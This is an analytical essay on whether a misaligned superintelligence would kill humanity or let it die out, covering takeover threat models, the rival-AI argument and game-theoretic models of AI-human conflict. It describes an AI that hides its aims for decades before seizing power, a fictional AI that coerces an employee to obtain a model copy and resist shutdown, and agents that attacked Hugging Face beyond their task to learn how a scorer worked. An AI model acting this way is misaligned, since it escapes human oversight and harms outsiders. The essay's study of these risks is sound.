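# Would a Superintelligent AI Exterminate Humanity or Wait for It to Die Out?

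## What the question asks and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI worry that such a system might have aims its developers never intended and might become too powerful for humans to correct. Many fear that everyone would then die.

Why would a superintelligent AI go to the trouble of killing people if it could outlast them? A system that can copy itself and repair the machines it runs on has no natural lifespan, while nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a little over a century.

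The question assumes that humanity would die out if the AI waited long enough. But people who die are replaced by new generations, so an AI could outlast all eight billion people alive today without outlasting the species. The question also assumes that the AI would lose little by waiting and that it would gain something from a world without humans, since otherwise it would have no reason to wait for one.

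### Four courses

An AI more powerful than humans could exterminate humanity deliberately, cause its extinction as a by-product of some other project, wait for it to die out, or keep it alive.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a thought experiment that illustrates two of these. He imagines a very capable climate-control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings. This is deliberate extermination, but without hatred, since the deaths are only a means. According to Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Russell then supposes that a system forbidden to kill might convince people to have fewer children, until the human population reaches zero. That is assisted decline, which is one way of waiting. An AI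 could also wait and do nothing, until an asteroid or a fall in births that it did not encourage ended humanity.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of extinction as a by-product, in which an AI encloses the sun to harvest its energy and the Earth freezes. Such an AI might know that everyone would die, so extinction as a by-product need not be an accident. The essay also offers an analogy for the last course, keeping humans alive. Cars put most horses out of work, and the horses that remain do so because some people enjoy having them. An AI might keep humans for a similar reason, or because they are still useful. Live Science's opinion piece *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that humans would be useful, since people already toil to build server farms and add chip-making capacity, and that a superintelligence would therefore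 have little reason to get rid of them.

| Course | What the AI intends | What people die of | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate extermination | Everyone's death, as an end or as a means | The AI's attack | Possibly very little time, depending on the AI's weapons |
| By-product extinction | Something else | Changes the AI makes to the Earth or the sun | As long as its projects take to ruin the human habitat |
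| Waiting, with assisted decline | Fewer humans, without killing any | Old age and other ordinary causes | About a century even if all births stopped at once |
| Waiting for natural extinction | To let events run | Causes the AI had no hand in | Unknown, with no upper limit |
| Keeping humans alive | Human survival | Ordinary causes, while new generations follow | Does not apply |

Assisted decline is hard to judge because the AI shortens nobody's life yet is responsible for the end of the species. Someone who objects only to killing will find little wrong with it, while someone who cares whether humanity continues may find it nearly as bad as a massacre.

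### Waiting before striking and waiting instead of striking

"The AI would wait" can mean two different things, which people often confuse. Yampolskiy's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes the first. The AI is functionally immortal, so decades mean little to it. It spends them building trust, accumulating resources and working its way into power grids, finance, health care and supply chains, until humans depend on it for essential decisions and could hardly resist. Then it openly asserts its dominance. The research group AI Impacts also notes a practical reason to wait, since an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself.

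An AI that waits for humanity to die out never attacks. It lets the population dwindle until an attack is unnecessary, whether or not it encourages the decline. An AI that plans to attack later also takes advantage of not aging, but it uses the time to make the attack safe for itself. Evidence that a clever AI would be patient therefore does not show that it would be harmless. If anything, an argument like Yampolskiy's makes a long peace less reassuring, because the two AIs could look the same from outside for decades.

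The first kind of waiting could still turn into the second. If Yampolskiy's AI succeeds and human resistance becomes negligible, the AI loses one of its main reasons to attack. It might as well leave people alone then, unless their survival gets in the way of something it wants.

### The agent the question assumes

An AI can choose among these courses only if humans cannot stop it. The point at which they no longer can is usually called takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover fairly strictly, as happening when AIs seize effectively all power, go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and are not controlled by any other group of humans. Power that the AIs gain by trading with humans, in deals they largely honour, does not count.

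"Misaligned" needs a narrower meaning here, because the word also covers trivial cases. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Such a system would give no reason to fear extinction. A dangerous AI would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense, and he describes two. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that harm. An AI with either fault could still care about people a little, which matters a good deal for whether it would let them live.

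According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes, almost any degree of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it would see that killing everyone is wrong, as people often do at first. The thesis doesn't give the probability that a particular way of training an AI will produce a particular goal.

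Its critics mostly attack the idea of intelligence behind it. Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on those goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a machine bent on making paperclips needs only the instrumental kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about animals, but a tiger's values don't include concern for humans. To rule out the lethal courses, a critic would have to show that intelligence brings such concern with it, which is a much bigger claim.

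The other standard assumption is that an AI would pursue instrumental goals, which help with almost any further aim. Häggström lists self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. The Cold Takes post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that an AI with any unintended aim will probably do better if nobody can turn it off, and that control of the whole world is useful for just about anything. This gives an AI a reason to take power away from humans, but not to kill them once they have none, unless they might build a rival AI or their habitat is in the way.

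Thorstad doubts that the argument gets even as far as the loss of power. He separates three claims that its defenders tend to merge:

- power would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it;
- they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the fear of takeover, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

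He also challenges the best-known attempt at a formal proof, a counting argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or enter one of two rooms, each of which leads to further states. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut itself down. But because shutdown is a single state and the rooms lead to several, most ways of reassigning the same values among the states produce an agent that prefers a room. On this argument, most possible goals favour staying switched on.

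Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large sealed network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter Dreamland and never leave. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting the possible goals on each side is a poor way to predict what a real agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second, because training does not assign goals at random.

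That is a good objection to the theorem. His evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model can recognise what people would want, but it shows much less about how a vastly more capable agent would act when nobody could stop it.

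Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The AI in this question is such an agent, so his doubt applies less to it than to ordinary AI systems.

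Others reject an earlier step in the scenario. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on AI, calls the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and that Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Bales himself thinks the threat is a real possibility, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

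The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that current AI systems could not yet cause a loss of human control, according to Computer Weekly. That judgement was eight months old by October 2026, which is a long time at the current rate of progress. Experts' views on how likely such a loss is vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

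### Losing control without dying out

The best-known argument for AI risk ends with humanity losing all power, which people could survive. Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, goes from the possibility of building powerful AI agents, through the difficulty of aligning them, to the full disempowerment of humanity. It adds that this would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction but also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

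Bales distinguishes three forms the loss could take. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do. Bales specifies "illegitimate" because power over others need not disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, and even to obtain food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses all influence over where civilisation goes, even if daily life remains pleasant. AIs might seize that influence, or people might gradually hand it over without a takeover.

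Extinction would also disenfranchise humanity, since no one would be left to make decisions. Humanity could be disenfranchised without going extinct, but Bales thinks disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction. At present, people who care whether humanity continues make many of the decisions that shape the world.

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. These numbers come from self-described low-effort notes on a very speculative topic and should be treated as rough guesses. Still, they show that someone who takes the danger seriously may see a large gap between takeover and extinction, because a takeover could kill billions of people without ending the species.

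Redwood's 25% also depends on what counts as extinction. Redwood means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and it excludes cases where people make an informed decision to die out. A decline that lasted four centuries would therefore not count. Russell's climate system is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether people whom a superintelligence has talked out of having children have made an informed decision. Anyone who thinks they have not, or who would also count the slower decline, has a reason to put the risk of extinction somewhat higher than Redwood does.

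## Indifference and malice

Whether a death counts as an AI's doing is one matter, and what part the death plays in the AI's plans is another. An agent can stand in at least five relations to a death it is responsible for. Suppose that an AI is damming a river above a small town:

- It might want the deaths as an end. It floods the valley because it wants the townspeople dead.
- It might use the deaths as a means. The townspeople would sabotage the dam, so it floods the valley to get rid of them.
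- It might foresee the deaths as a side effect. It wants electricity, and it fills the reservoir knowing that the people below will drown.
- It might fail to foresee the deaths. It fills the reservoir without realising that anyone lives there.
- It might let the deaths happen. A natural flood is coming, and the AI could hold it back but does nothing.

If everyone escaped to the hills before the water arrived, an AI that wanted them dead would go after them. An AI that was worried about sabotage would go after them only if they could still reach the dam. An AI that only wanted electricity would be as satisfied as if they had drowned, since their deaths would not have given it any more electricity.

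Malice is wanting people's deaths, or other harm to them, as an end. The threat motive treats the deaths as a means. An indifferent AI gives people's lives no weight, so it doesn't want them dead for its own sake, but it could still have any other reason to kill them. It would fill the reservoir even if there were people below it, and it would drown the saboteurs on purpose if that were the easiest way to protect the dam. Russell's climate system is indifferent in this sense.

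Harming people doesn't prove that an AI is indifferent to them, either. An AI that floods the town for electricity may care about the townspeople a little but about electricity more, or it may care about people a great deal and not have known the town was there. Ignorance is a poor explanation for a superintelligence killing a whole species, though, and researchers at the think tank RAND doubt that humanity could go extinct by accident.

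An AI that waits for natural extinction lets the deaths happen. Assisted decline does not fit the list well, because the AI changes how many people are born, not when anyone dies.

These distinctions also help predict what would change an AI's decision. An AI that feared sabotage might spare people who could no longer commit it. An AI that wanted only electricity might move the town if it had some small reason to. Neither an inability to commit sabotage nor a small reason to move them would protect people from an AI that wanted them dead.

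### The line about atoms

The best-known statement of the danger from indifference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It seems to have first appeared in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006). He wrote that an unfriendly AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The draft is dated 31 August 2006, although the book didn't come out until 2008. The line may be a few months older than that draft, since Yudkowsky was already answering criticism of a draft in an e-mail in June 2006.

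Yudkowsky's original claim was narrower than the slogan it became. It concerned an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which he imagined a fast enough mind might obtain in about a week. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which he argued would be fatal unless the AI considered the effect on people.

Yudkowsky's point is that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to exterminate them. It takes a separate argument to show that anyone will build an AI with no concern for people. Human bodies would also add little to the AI's supply of raw material. Eight billion people weighing 50 kilograms each come to about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that was short of atoms would gain very little by taking ours. His line about atoms is more plausible if "atoms" stands for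 everything people need to stay alive, including farmland, air and sunlight.

It also leaves open whether the killing would be intentional. The AI wants the matter in your body, and it would be just as satisfied if you could somehow survive losing your atoms. By the test of the escaping townspeople, your death is therefore a side effect. But taking somebody apart is such a direct way of killing them that most people would call it deliberate.

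Yudkowsky later made the point in economic terms. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, needn't hate you, because leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost is what you give up by not putting something to another use. This goes further than the 2006 version because it means the AI loses something whenever it spares you. For a truly indifferent AI, even a tiny loss is reason enough not to spare you, because it places no value on your survival.

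*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would exploit the biosphere whenever it got more energy out than it put in, no matter how much energy it could also get elsewhere. The paper therefore rejects the common hope that an AI would leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids instead because space holds so much more energy, since the AI could do both.

But by the same reasoning, if an AI would give up very little by sparing people, a very slight preference for their survival would be enough to save them, and a very slight preference for their deaths could matter more than the resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this objection in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and he sees many ways in which an AI might care a little, for better or worse, about the civilisation that created it. He thinks an AI might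 kill everyone out of complete indifference, but that conflict between AIs is a more likely cause. This seems a fair criticism of the slogan, since not caring at all is only one of many possible attitudes. But an AI that cared a little about humans might still not want them to live as they would choose.

Harm without hostility already happens on a smaller scale. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to be seeking information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026)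 adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The incident shows that capable agents can harm outsiders who merely have something they want. It gives much less evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools to read much of the transcripts, and they say these tools are often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influences its behavior. More importantly, nobody's life was at stake, so the agents never had to choose between a life and a better score.

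### Whose intention it is

The people who build a dangerous AI don't have to be malicious either. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first communist revolutionaries, who expected workers' lives to improve, and concludes that the people behind huge catastrophes don't have to be evil or even unusually stupid. So for any extinction that involves AI, we can ask whether anyone meant to kill, and if so, who.

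In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sort such extinctions by who, if anyone, intended them. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. Their categories are, in order, unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by the AI itself. They put a case that fits several categories in the earliest one, so they attribute an omnicide to the AI only when no human intended it. They illustrate each category with a story.

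| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | What the killing is for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outcompete people, and solar panels replace farmland until most people starve | Nothing, since the deaths are a side effect |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger attack, until the war is global | Defence and retaliation |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine to bargain with | Leverage |
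| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Everyone's death, for reasons that range from revenge to pity |
| The AI itself | AIs win a war, build an economy that needs no people and harvest the biosphere | Materials and fuel |

The last story is closest to this report's question. It begins in a society that lets general-purpose AIs affect only people who have consented, but gives narrower systems more freedom. One narrower system, which makes content for a social media company, works out that humans might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over a copy of a general-purpose AI. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

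Fewer than half of humans side with the AIs, but that side wins a war that kills a large part of the population. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under the AIs' rule, and many fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the AIs secretly build a robot workforce. Once they no longer need people to run the economy, they harvest living things, including the survivors, to make a new generation of carbon-based AI systems.

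The AIs in this story need not hate anyone. The social media system acts at first because humans might switch it off, a threat motive, and the AIs finally kill the survivors for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Critch and Tsimerman still count the killing as intended, as most people would. In the five stories, only human characters set out to end humanity for its own sake, and some of them believe they are ending suffering.

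Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" broadly. If a killer intends to kill only some people but almost everyone dies, they call the whole omnicide intentional. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats bystanders who die in a murder as murder victims too. The drone war therefore counts as intentional even though no government wanted humanity to end. It would not be deliberate extermination, which requires the aim of killing everyone.

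The boundary at the other end is also blurry. In the starvation story the machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", but the omnicide counts as unintentional, presumably because most people die of hunger. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and apologise in case the omission is a moral failing, so their taxonomy has no place for assisted decline.

### Ants, horses and cattle

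Arguments about indifference often turn to how humans treat animals, since we have great power over them and mostly don't hate them.

It takes little hostility to kill something much weaker than oneself. A builder digging the foundations of a house may destroy an ants' nest, though he has nothing against ants and may not know they are there. But the comparison is a poor guide to extinction, because ants thrive despite builders. Each building covers a small patch of ground, and ants live on the rest and soon move into the new garden. For humans to die out in the same way, the AI would have to build over everything or ruin what it left. That may well happen, but it is an extra assumption that the comparison makes easy to overlook.

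Unlike us, ants also did not create the builder and could not create another. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build a second, so the first could have a reason to remove them that no builder has for removing ants. On the other hand, people could at least ask a superintelligence to change its plans, which ants can't do with a builder.

Horses show how a population can shrink when it stops being useful. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that their numbers fell dramatically once cars had replaced them. This required no ill will. People decided how many foals were born and paid for the horses' feed, so when horses were no longer worth the expense, their owners had good reason to breed fewer. Humans, by contrast, decide for themselves whether to have children, and they grow their own food. Losing their jobs to machines would not reduce their numbers unless the machines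 also took the farmland or gained influence over births. The horse is therefore a better model of assisted decline than of a massacre.

Cattle seem more encouraging because humans keep so many, though *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that this is partly because nobody yet knows how to take a cow apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat without cows, the number of cows may collapse. A sufficiently capable AI could do the equivalent with humans, replacing them with better workers or trading partners. A superintelligence might eventually be able to do this but might not be able to just after a takeover, so usefulness could still protect people for a while.

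If an AI kept humans as servants, their usefulness could preserve the species while doing very little for its members. Farmers, for example, keep a herd going but kill most of its animals long before old age.

These comparisons aren't really about indifference, because humans aren't quite indifferent to animals. Some people keep horses they have no use for, and others pay to protect species they will never see. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans in that way. If so, the survival of so many animals is less reassuring than it seems, since some survive only because people like them. If an AI did care about us slightly, our treatment of animals would be a better guide to how it would treat us.

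Even then, an AI that liked humans might not leave them as they are. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that people who set out to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that preserved humanity in the same spirit might end up with a facsimile of it.

### Where malice could come from

It isn't obvious why a superintelligence would want people dead as an end in itself. Human hatred has roots in rivalry and revenge that a machine doesn't share, although an AI that learns from human writing will read a lot about both. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on takeover, suggests two ways an AI could come to want to kill or harm people.

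One is through training. An AI may learn to pursue a stand-in for what its developers wanted, and because humans are so prominent in its training, the stand-in might be about humans in particular. This need not produce hatred. For example, an AI might want people to approve of it and rewire everyone's brains so that they do. Greenblatt counts that as death, since it would leave each person radically different without their informed consent. A reader of the notes imagines a similar AI that fills its world with crude simulated humans who praise its work around the clock. Such an AI would care about humans and bear them no hostility, but most of them would find its way of caring horrifying.

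The other way is through threats. An AI might harm people, or threaten to, to extract something from a party that cares about them, such as an alien civilisation. It might also carry out someone else's threat for payment. This harm would be a means to an end rather than malice, but the victims might not notice the difference, because an effective threat involves whatever they or their protectors fear most.

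Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill humans, though the chance is not negligible, and that such wishes would account for a small fraction of the deaths after a takeover. He does not see why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of humans. He also expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would settle on something more general than the condition of the people who happen to be alive.

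Reflection could also wear away an AI's fondness for living people, which Greenblatt elsewhere gives as one reason to expect that some would survive, so the argument from reflection doesn't by itself show that hatred is less likely than fondness. His conclusion is probably right, but a better reason for it is that developers train their systems to be helpful and penalise hostility. Mild dislike is easier to imagine than hatred. Christiano's comment includes the possibility that AIs "may just not like humans very much", and that might be enough for an AI not to spare people if sparing them brings it almost no benefit.

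### Death and worse than death

An indifferent AI that remade the planet would probably kill everyone. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and rapid industrial growth directed by the AI could easily take away at least one of these. According to Redwood Research, if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product. The AI would have no reason to make anyone suffer along the way, and it could do no further harm once everyone was dead.

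An AI that wanted people to suffer, or that held them hostage, would have a reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks that hostage-taking would likely lead to outcomes worse than death.

A malicious AI that only wanted people dead would leave them no worse off than an indifferent one. Indifference can also cause great misery when the victims are useful, as the lives of many farm animals show. But an indifferent AI would cause suffering only as a by-product of getting something it wanted, while a malicious one might try to cause as much as possible.

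Threats could also arise without the dealings with aliens that Greenblatt discusses. Christiano suggests that a relatively weak AI might threaten people during a takeover, and carry out the threats, to make them back down. It would have a reason to do this only while people could still interfere.

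## Whether humans would be a threat worth removing

Humans could interfere with an AI by switching it off, attacking its data centers or building another AI to oppose it. But people who threaten an AI now may be harmless later, and an AI can often make them harmless without killing them. An AI would have reason to exterminate humanity as a threat only if nearly everyone posed a lasting danger to it and killing them all was the easiest way to end that danger.

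### Shutdown and armed resistance

While humans own the computers an AI runs on, they can shut it down or retrain it to pursue a different goal. Either would usually prevent it from achieving its present goal. If it resisted, they could cut off its electricity or bomb its data centres.

Neither threat gives an AI much reason to kill everyone, because most people couldn't shut down a data centre. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would want to control the power stations, the weapons and the people who operate them. It would gain nothing by killing a farmer in Peru. Both threats would also end once the AI had taken over.

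In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that if an AI were still at war with humans, killing most of them might be the easiest way to win. He finds this especially plausible for a fairly weak AI, which might have no other way to make sure that people weren't a threat. Even then, the AI would have little need to hunt down the last survivors once it had won.

### The rival-AI argument

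The fear of a rival could give an AI a reason to worry about people it has already defeated. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, argues roughly as follows:

1. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another.
2. The second could endanger the first, even if humans alone could not.
3. Killing humans would be easier than guarding against a second superintelligence for ever.
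4. So an indifferent AI would kill them.

The first premise is plausible soon after a superintelligence appears, because its builders would still know how to build one and other companies might be close behind. The premise is weaker after a takeover. Training a powerful AI takes data centres full of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. An AI that held effectively all power would control those factories, and it would probably want the chips for itself.

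The AI could therefore remove the chips and laboratories and leave the people. People would still know how to start again, so the AI would have to keep watching them. But a chip factory is much easier to spot than a conspiracy, because it is enormous, uses a lot of electricity and depends on many specialised suppliers. If people found a way to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, the AI might have to take those as well, leaving humanity with fairly primitive technology. Soares agrees that humanity would not count as dying if it were confined to the solar system and held at a low level of technology for ever, but he thinks this outcome is unlikely.

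The second premise is also weaker than it looks. A new superintelligence would start with whatever resources its makers had hidden, while the first would have a whole planet's industry and perhaps years of further improvement. The newcomer might still do some damage, or demand a share of the first AI's resources in exchange for peace. But the first AI would need defences even if every human were dead, because its own copies might develop different aims and it might one day meet an alien civilisation. The same defences would help against anything humans built.

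### Guarding people instead of killing them

Soares expects the AI to find it harder to guard humans, whom he calls "clever antagonists," than to kill them. It would need surveillance that could detect and stop every attempt to build a rival, while people did their best to subvert it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, replies in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. He estimates that the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also look after people's homes and run the local machinery. He expects a society of AIs to have such secure machines everywhere, so guarding humans would only require some more of them.

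Rough arithmetic supports Shulman, at least for an AI that has spread into space. A trillionth of the sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, or nearly 48,000 watts for each of eight billion people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the AI could use that power to feed everyone and still run dozens of today's most powerful AI chips per person.

Guards would take up a much larger share of the available power for an AI that had not yet left the Earth. One 1,000-watt guard for each person would use 8 trillion watts, more than twice what the world's power stations now generate. In its early years, the AI would need a method that used less power, such as watching only the people and places that could plausibly produce a rival.

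Soares is surely right that some people would try to escape surveillance, and one success might be enough to threaten the AI. But they would be trying to outwit an AI that had already outwitted humanity during the takeover and had grown stronger since. The argument holds only if the AI is able to kill everyone but unable to watch them. An AI could be in that position, especially just after a takeover, when it might have weapons but few robots, though probably not for long.

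### How the motive changes with power

Suppose that an AI is indifferent to people and has no use for them. Let *K* be the cost of killing everyone and *G* the cost of guarding them, and let *p* be the chance that people get past the guards and cause a loss *L*. The AI does better by killing them whenever

*K* < *G* + *pL*.

An AI has the strongest motive to remove humans as a threat when they could still beat it, but that is also when attacking them is most dangerous. The right-hand side is large because the AI may lose everything if it leaves people free. *K* is also large, because an attack might fail and the AI may still depend on human workers to keep its machines running.

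All of these burdens shrink as the AI gains power. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion by spending well under a trillionth of its resources. Even if "serious trouble" meant losing everything, *G* + *pL* would be at most about a billionth of the AI's resources. Only an AI almost perfectly indifferent to humans would kill everyone to save so little.

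This doesn't prove that an indifferent AI would spare people. For a sufficiently powerful AI, *K* might be even smaller. Soares also has a point about guarding forever, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster each year adds up to about a 63% chance over a billion years. To keep the total risk low, the AI would need the annual risk to keep falling, which it might if the AI's lead over humans kept growing.

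### Humans caught between AIs

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. In such a conflict, an AI might lose everything by developing a few days later than it could have, whereas an AI with no competitors would lose very little.

For example, two AIs at war might each be doubling their stock of factories every ten days. If one gets two days ahead, it has about 15% more factories than the other, which might decide the war. Each would then risk losing if it left farmland alone or slowed down to keep the air breathable. Farmland that would be worth almost nothing to either AI in peacetime could become worth taking.

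In this scenario, humans die even if neither AI sees them as a threat, because the threat each AI faces is the other AI. Surrendering or losing their weapons and laboratories would not protect them. Humans could also become targets if they helped one side, for instance by running its power stations.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree because they differ on how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI can pull far ahead quickly, any war will be short and the winner will have time to spare. If several AIs stay closely matched, humans could be in danger for much longer. The rival-AI argument is also weaker in that case, because equally powerful competitors are a more pressing threat to an AI than anything humans might build next.

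### A game in which both sides attack

Each side might also attack because it expects the other to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs with different goals. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability, which have some chance of defeating humanity but could also lose.

Each side can attack or leave the other alone. A human attack need not involve weapons. It includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, which companies do with unsatisfactory software all the time. An AI's attack includes anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first:

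| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. Humans face the same payoffs, so they attack too, and each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

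The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, that attacking is better than defending, and that war is destructive, especially when both sides attack. They also assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently to prevent a counterattack. The company that owns an AI has an extra reason to act rashly, since it would get most of the benefit of shutting the AI down while everyone else shared the risk of retaliation.

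With these payoffs, the AI would attack even if it were certain that humans would leave it alone, so the war doesn't depend on fear. Fear matters in a slightly different game, where a successful surprise attack destroys so much that it is worth only 2,500 to the attacker. Peace, at 3,000, is then the best outcome for both sides, and each will keep it if it trusts the other enough. But the AI will attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that humans will. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this kind of game is another possible model, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

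### Why the two sides might not make a deal

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer some peaceful division of it. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, takes this idea from research on wars between states. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gave each of them more than 40%.

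Goldstein sees several reasons why AIs and humans might fail to agree on a peaceful settlement. One is that they might disagree about who would win a war. If each side thought it had a 70% chance, each would expect to get 56% from a war, and no division can give both that much. Humans find it hard to measure what AIs can do and have never fought one, so a mistake of this size is quite possible.

The balance of power might also be changing. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning today, humans can expect 56% from an immediate war. If its chance later rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and has no reason to accept less, which leaves humans at most 28%. The AI may promise today not to use its future strength, but humans can't enforce that promise. Humans therefore have a reason to attack before the AI grows stronger, and the AI, foreseeing this, has a reason to attack first. Goldstein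 compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from gaining nuclear weapons.

A compromise over an off switch would have the same problem. Accepting the switch would make the AI weaker, and humans could then use the switch to demand more.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare the other side's civilians so that the other side will spare theirs, but AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. He suggests measures that could make a deal easier, such as better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth and even a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. These might help with AIs that have not yet overtaken humans, but they would do little to restrain one that already had.

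### What trade would change

Salib and Goldstein argue that a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless by itself. If one side broke it and won, the courts that could have enforced it would have been destroyed along with the losing side.

Giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off looks more promising, but they argue it would be fragile. Humans would be giving something up, so AIs would expect them to revoke the right when it became burdensome. Small changes to the payoffs can also make the right useless. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have no reason to offer a concession large enough to satisfy the AIs.

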